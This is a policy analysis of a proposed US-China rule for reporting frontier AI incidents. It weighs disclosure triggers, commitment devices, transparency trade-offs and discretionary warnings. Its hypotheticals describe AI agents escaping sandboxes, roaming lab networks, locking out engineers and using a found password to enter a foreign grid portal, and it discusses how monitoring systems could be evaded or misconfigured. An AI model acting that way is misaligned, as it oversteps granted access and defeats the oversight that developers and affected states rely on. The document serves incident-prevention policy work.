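Suppose an agent finds a working password on a public website and uses it to log in to the supplier portal of B's grid company. Nobody gave the agent permission, but A could argue that the access was authorized because the portal accepted the password. The portal may also run on a rented server in a third country, so A could say that the agent never accessed a computer in B. B could ask for wording that covers any computer its companies use, but A often wouldn't know whose computer it was.

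Suppose, as a near miss, that an agent breaks out of its sandbox and roams the laboratory's internal network for 40 minutes before engineers cut it off. A owes no immediate notice and adds one to its quarterly count. If the agent had locked the engineers out for over an hour, A could say that the developer still owned the machines, while B could say that it no longer controlled them. B would have good reason to want details of even the shorter episode, because its own laboratories may use the same sandbox software.

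The table compares the specimen rule with three sets of published criteria.

| Event | Specimen rule | *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | Karson and Koh | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Notice | Nothing until someone uses the model to do harm | Covered if the thief is not a state | Escalate |
| Agent in a foreign system | Notice | Nothing until losses or disruption pass the threshold | Covered if it calls for a large-scale response | Escalate if the developer has lost control |
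| Near miss in a laboratory | Quarterly count | Nothing | Probably not covered | Alert if the failure could affect others |

Gomez and colleagues' near-miss test depends on whether the failure could recur in other systems or countries. To apply it, A would have to guess what B's laboratories run. Under the specimen rule, A's officials would only have to say what their own records show. B could check their answer later only if it saw those records.

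### Taking decisions away from the sender

Careful wording can't stop officials who have decided to break a rule. Each of the usual commitment devices removes part of the decision from their control, but a determined government could get around all of them.

A domestic law could require laboratories to file notices directly with B's center, without a minister's approval. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, argues that a channel modelled on the nuclear centers is pointless without regulation of AI companies. Those centers pass on what governments do, whereas some recent AI break-ins became known only because companies reported them. But a government that passes such a law can also override it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic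 to restrict foreign access to its newest models, and the company responded by withdrawing a model it had released three days earlier. A similar order could forbid a laboratory to contact B, and it might well arrive within the two hours.

If a state had to file every notice with an international secretariat at the moment it sent it, it couldn't later deny having sent the notice, backdate it or give other countries a different account. It could still file nothing, and the secretariat would notice only if, like WHO, it could act on reports from other sources. The current US government would probably reject the idea. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

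Third-party monitoring takes away A's control over what anyone notices. Inspectors in a laboratory might see an escape that A's officials would prefer to overlook. A could respond by moving risky work to a site the inspectors don't know about, delaying their visas, or restricting what they may pass on, much as Anthropic's redactions restricted what METR could publish.

Automated transmission removes the need for officials to approve each warning. Suppose A's laboratories detect half of all dangers and officials forward 80 percent of what they hear. B then learns of 40 percent of dangers, just short of the 42 percent it needs to be reassured by silence in the concealment example. If a machine forwards everything, B learns of 50 percent, which is enough. A could evade the machine by running an experiment on computers that have no sensor, or by changing the software's definition of an escape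 so that it covers fewer events. An hourly test signal would reveal a device that had stopped working, but not one that someone had misconfigured.

A treaty could require a year's notice before either side withdraws, which would stop A from leaving on the night of an escape. Giving notice would also make B wary. But a government can stop complying without withdrawing, as India did when it held the Indus treaty in abeyance and Russia did when it suspended New START.

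Under reciprocal suspension, A stops receiving B's notices if B discovers that A has broken the rule. This deters A only to the extent that A values those notices. If American laboratories are ahead and have most of the serious incidents, Washington may care less about Chinese notices than Beijing does about American ones. In the concealment example, with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, full reciprocity lowered the discount factor needed to keep A honest from 0.93 to 0.88. If A values B's notices only a fifth as much, it falls only to 0.92. A could also accuse B of a breach first and present its own silence as the response.

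Monitoring and automated transmission probably bind A most tightly, especially when used together, because inspectors can check what the automated system is set to report. They also reveal the most to B about A's laboratories.

### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that a state is complying, but the same monitoring can expose the state to attack. Let c be the least transparency that would convince B that A is complying, and s the most that A can allow without endangering itself. A deal is possible only if

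c ≤ s.

Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined agreements on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. In Iraq, the services that guarded Saddam Hussein also helped hide weapons, so inspectors who investigated the hiding places also learned how he was protected.

Complete laboratory logs would help B greatly in checking whether A had reported every escape. But they would also show which models A was training, how its sandboxes worked and which intrusions its monitors missed, all of which would help B steal the weights or sabotage the work. Even the notices could reveal A's progress. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that if AI took months or years to reach a decisive advantage, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A series of notices about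 increasingly capable agents would help it notice.

The natural reply is that notices can be brief and omit technical detail. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggested that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. The reply is strong when an agent is in B's network, because B most urgently needs a list of its own affected machines, and A reveals little by providing one.

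The reply is much weaker for stolen weights. B's intelligence service could learn from a one-line notice that a very valuable file has been stolen, and only a handful of laboratories could have lost it. A might reasonably ask for a longer deadline for reporting thefts, though B would then have less time to prepare for whoever has the model.

Brief notices also do nothing to prove that A's silence is honest. To check that, B needs to know what A's laboratories recorded on the nights when A sent no notice, and in those cases c is high and s is low.

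Cryptography could narrow the gap. With each hourly test signal, A could send a digital fingerprint of that hour's logs, which would reveal nothing useful about them but would no longer match if someone altered them. A year later, inspectors would pick some hours at random and A would open the logs from those hours. B could then detect tampering without seeing anything current. B still couldn't detect events that were never logged, and A might refuse to open the logs from the worst hour.

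### The case for leaving it to officials

Any list of incidents that require disclosure may omit dangers that emerge after it is drafted. Few people in 2024 would have thought to list agents that coordinate through an abandoned wiki. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* notes that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. A trigger based on laboratory logs would never activate for such a campaign, whereas an official with discretion can warn about any incident. Officials who get used to a list may also come to see unlisted incidents as someone else's responsibility.

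A false alarm could do more damage than the incident it describes. The experts whose proposals AsiaOne reports warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. An automatic form stating that A's agent was inside B's command network might look like a cover story. A receiver that fears missing an attack more than it fears a false alarm would be especially dangerous to alarm. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the authors worried mainly about missed alarms, unlike American military analysts. (Those authors were not the people who would answer the hotline.)

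In the opening grid example, even a small risk of this kind can reverse the case for a rule. Over 1,000 nights, the rule's 45 correct notices save B 4 units each, and B loses 1 unit to each of its 95 false alarms, for a net gain of 85. The reluctant sender, who uses discretion, sends 15 correct warnings and 19 false ones, for a net gain of 41. Suppose that any notice, true or false, might set off a crisis in which B loses 100 units. The rule produces 140 notices and the reluctant sender only 34, so B is better off with the reluctant sender if more than about one notice in 240 sets off a crisis.

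Nobody knows the real figure, but familiarity should lower it, since a form that arrives every quarter is less alarming than one nobody has seen before. This is a good reason to include the quarterly count of near misses. Karson and Koh likewise want routine exchanges to keep their channel working.

Discretion also leaves room for private diplomacy. An official can telephone a counterpart, admit that engineers are still investigating and ask B to hold back, which a standard form would not allow. Once notices are obligatory, each side can accuse the other of breaches or demand something in return for compliance. Karson and Koh identify Chinese demands for concessions as a key American concern even about a voluntary channel. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore propose only regular technical exchanges and perhaps a commitment to reach out when something urgent happens, without a binding treaty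 or even shared norms. Their model is the 2024 statement in which the American and Chinese presidents both affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, without either making his own restraint conditional on the other's.

Discretionary communication between the United States and China has a poor record, however. Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. A disclosure rule would help because the leaders would have approved the message long before the incident, and a junior officer would only have to send it.

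A notification rule would help less when the other government doesn't answer. Lim and Kok recall that after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the Americans wanted to explain but couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. The specimen rule therefore requires an acknowledgement within 15 minutes, but a government that wants to show its anger can ignore that requirement too.

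### A fixed minimum with voluntary warnings

A and B could agree on a short list of grave events that always require a notice and remain free to warn each other about anything else. The International Health Regulations already combine listed diseases with confidential consultation about doubtful cases. This would answer much of the objection about unforeseen events, and the short list would limit the number of automatic alarms. But B may find a voluntary warning harder to believe if the rule has not triggered a notice.

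In the grid example, B's estimate of danger falls from 5 percent to 0.6 percent when no notice comes. If A then telephones with a warning anyway, B is harder to persuade. To raise B's estimate above its 20 percent threshold, the call would have to be about 43 times as likely on a dangerous night as on a harmless one, compared with 4.75 times without the rule. B may also suspect that A looked at the facts, saw that they didn't meet the condition and is now exaggerating.

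The problem largely disappears if the trigger could not have detected the danger. Suppose A warns B about an agent that has been loose for 40 minutes, but the rule requires a notice only after an hour. At that stage, none of the 50 dangerous nights would have produced a notice, and neither would 855 of the 950 harmless ones, so B's estimate of the danger before the call would be 5.5 percent. The call would need a ratio of only about 4.3. A should therefore begin any voluntary warning by explaining why the rule has not yet produced a notice, preferably with a fact that B can check.

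If the trigger should have fired and didn't, perhaps because a sensor failed, A will need evidence. A log entry that appears on 86 percent of dangerous nights and 2 percent of harmless ones would give the ratio of 43, if B could be sure that A had not forged it.

Voluntary warnings can also undermine the rule. If state A owes state B an embarrassing notice, it may prefer to tell B's ambassador privately and later claim that it told B everything. The agreement should therefore state that a voluntary warning never replaces a required notice. The two should also use different forms, so that if A exaggerates a few voluntary warnings, B can discount those without discounting the required notices.
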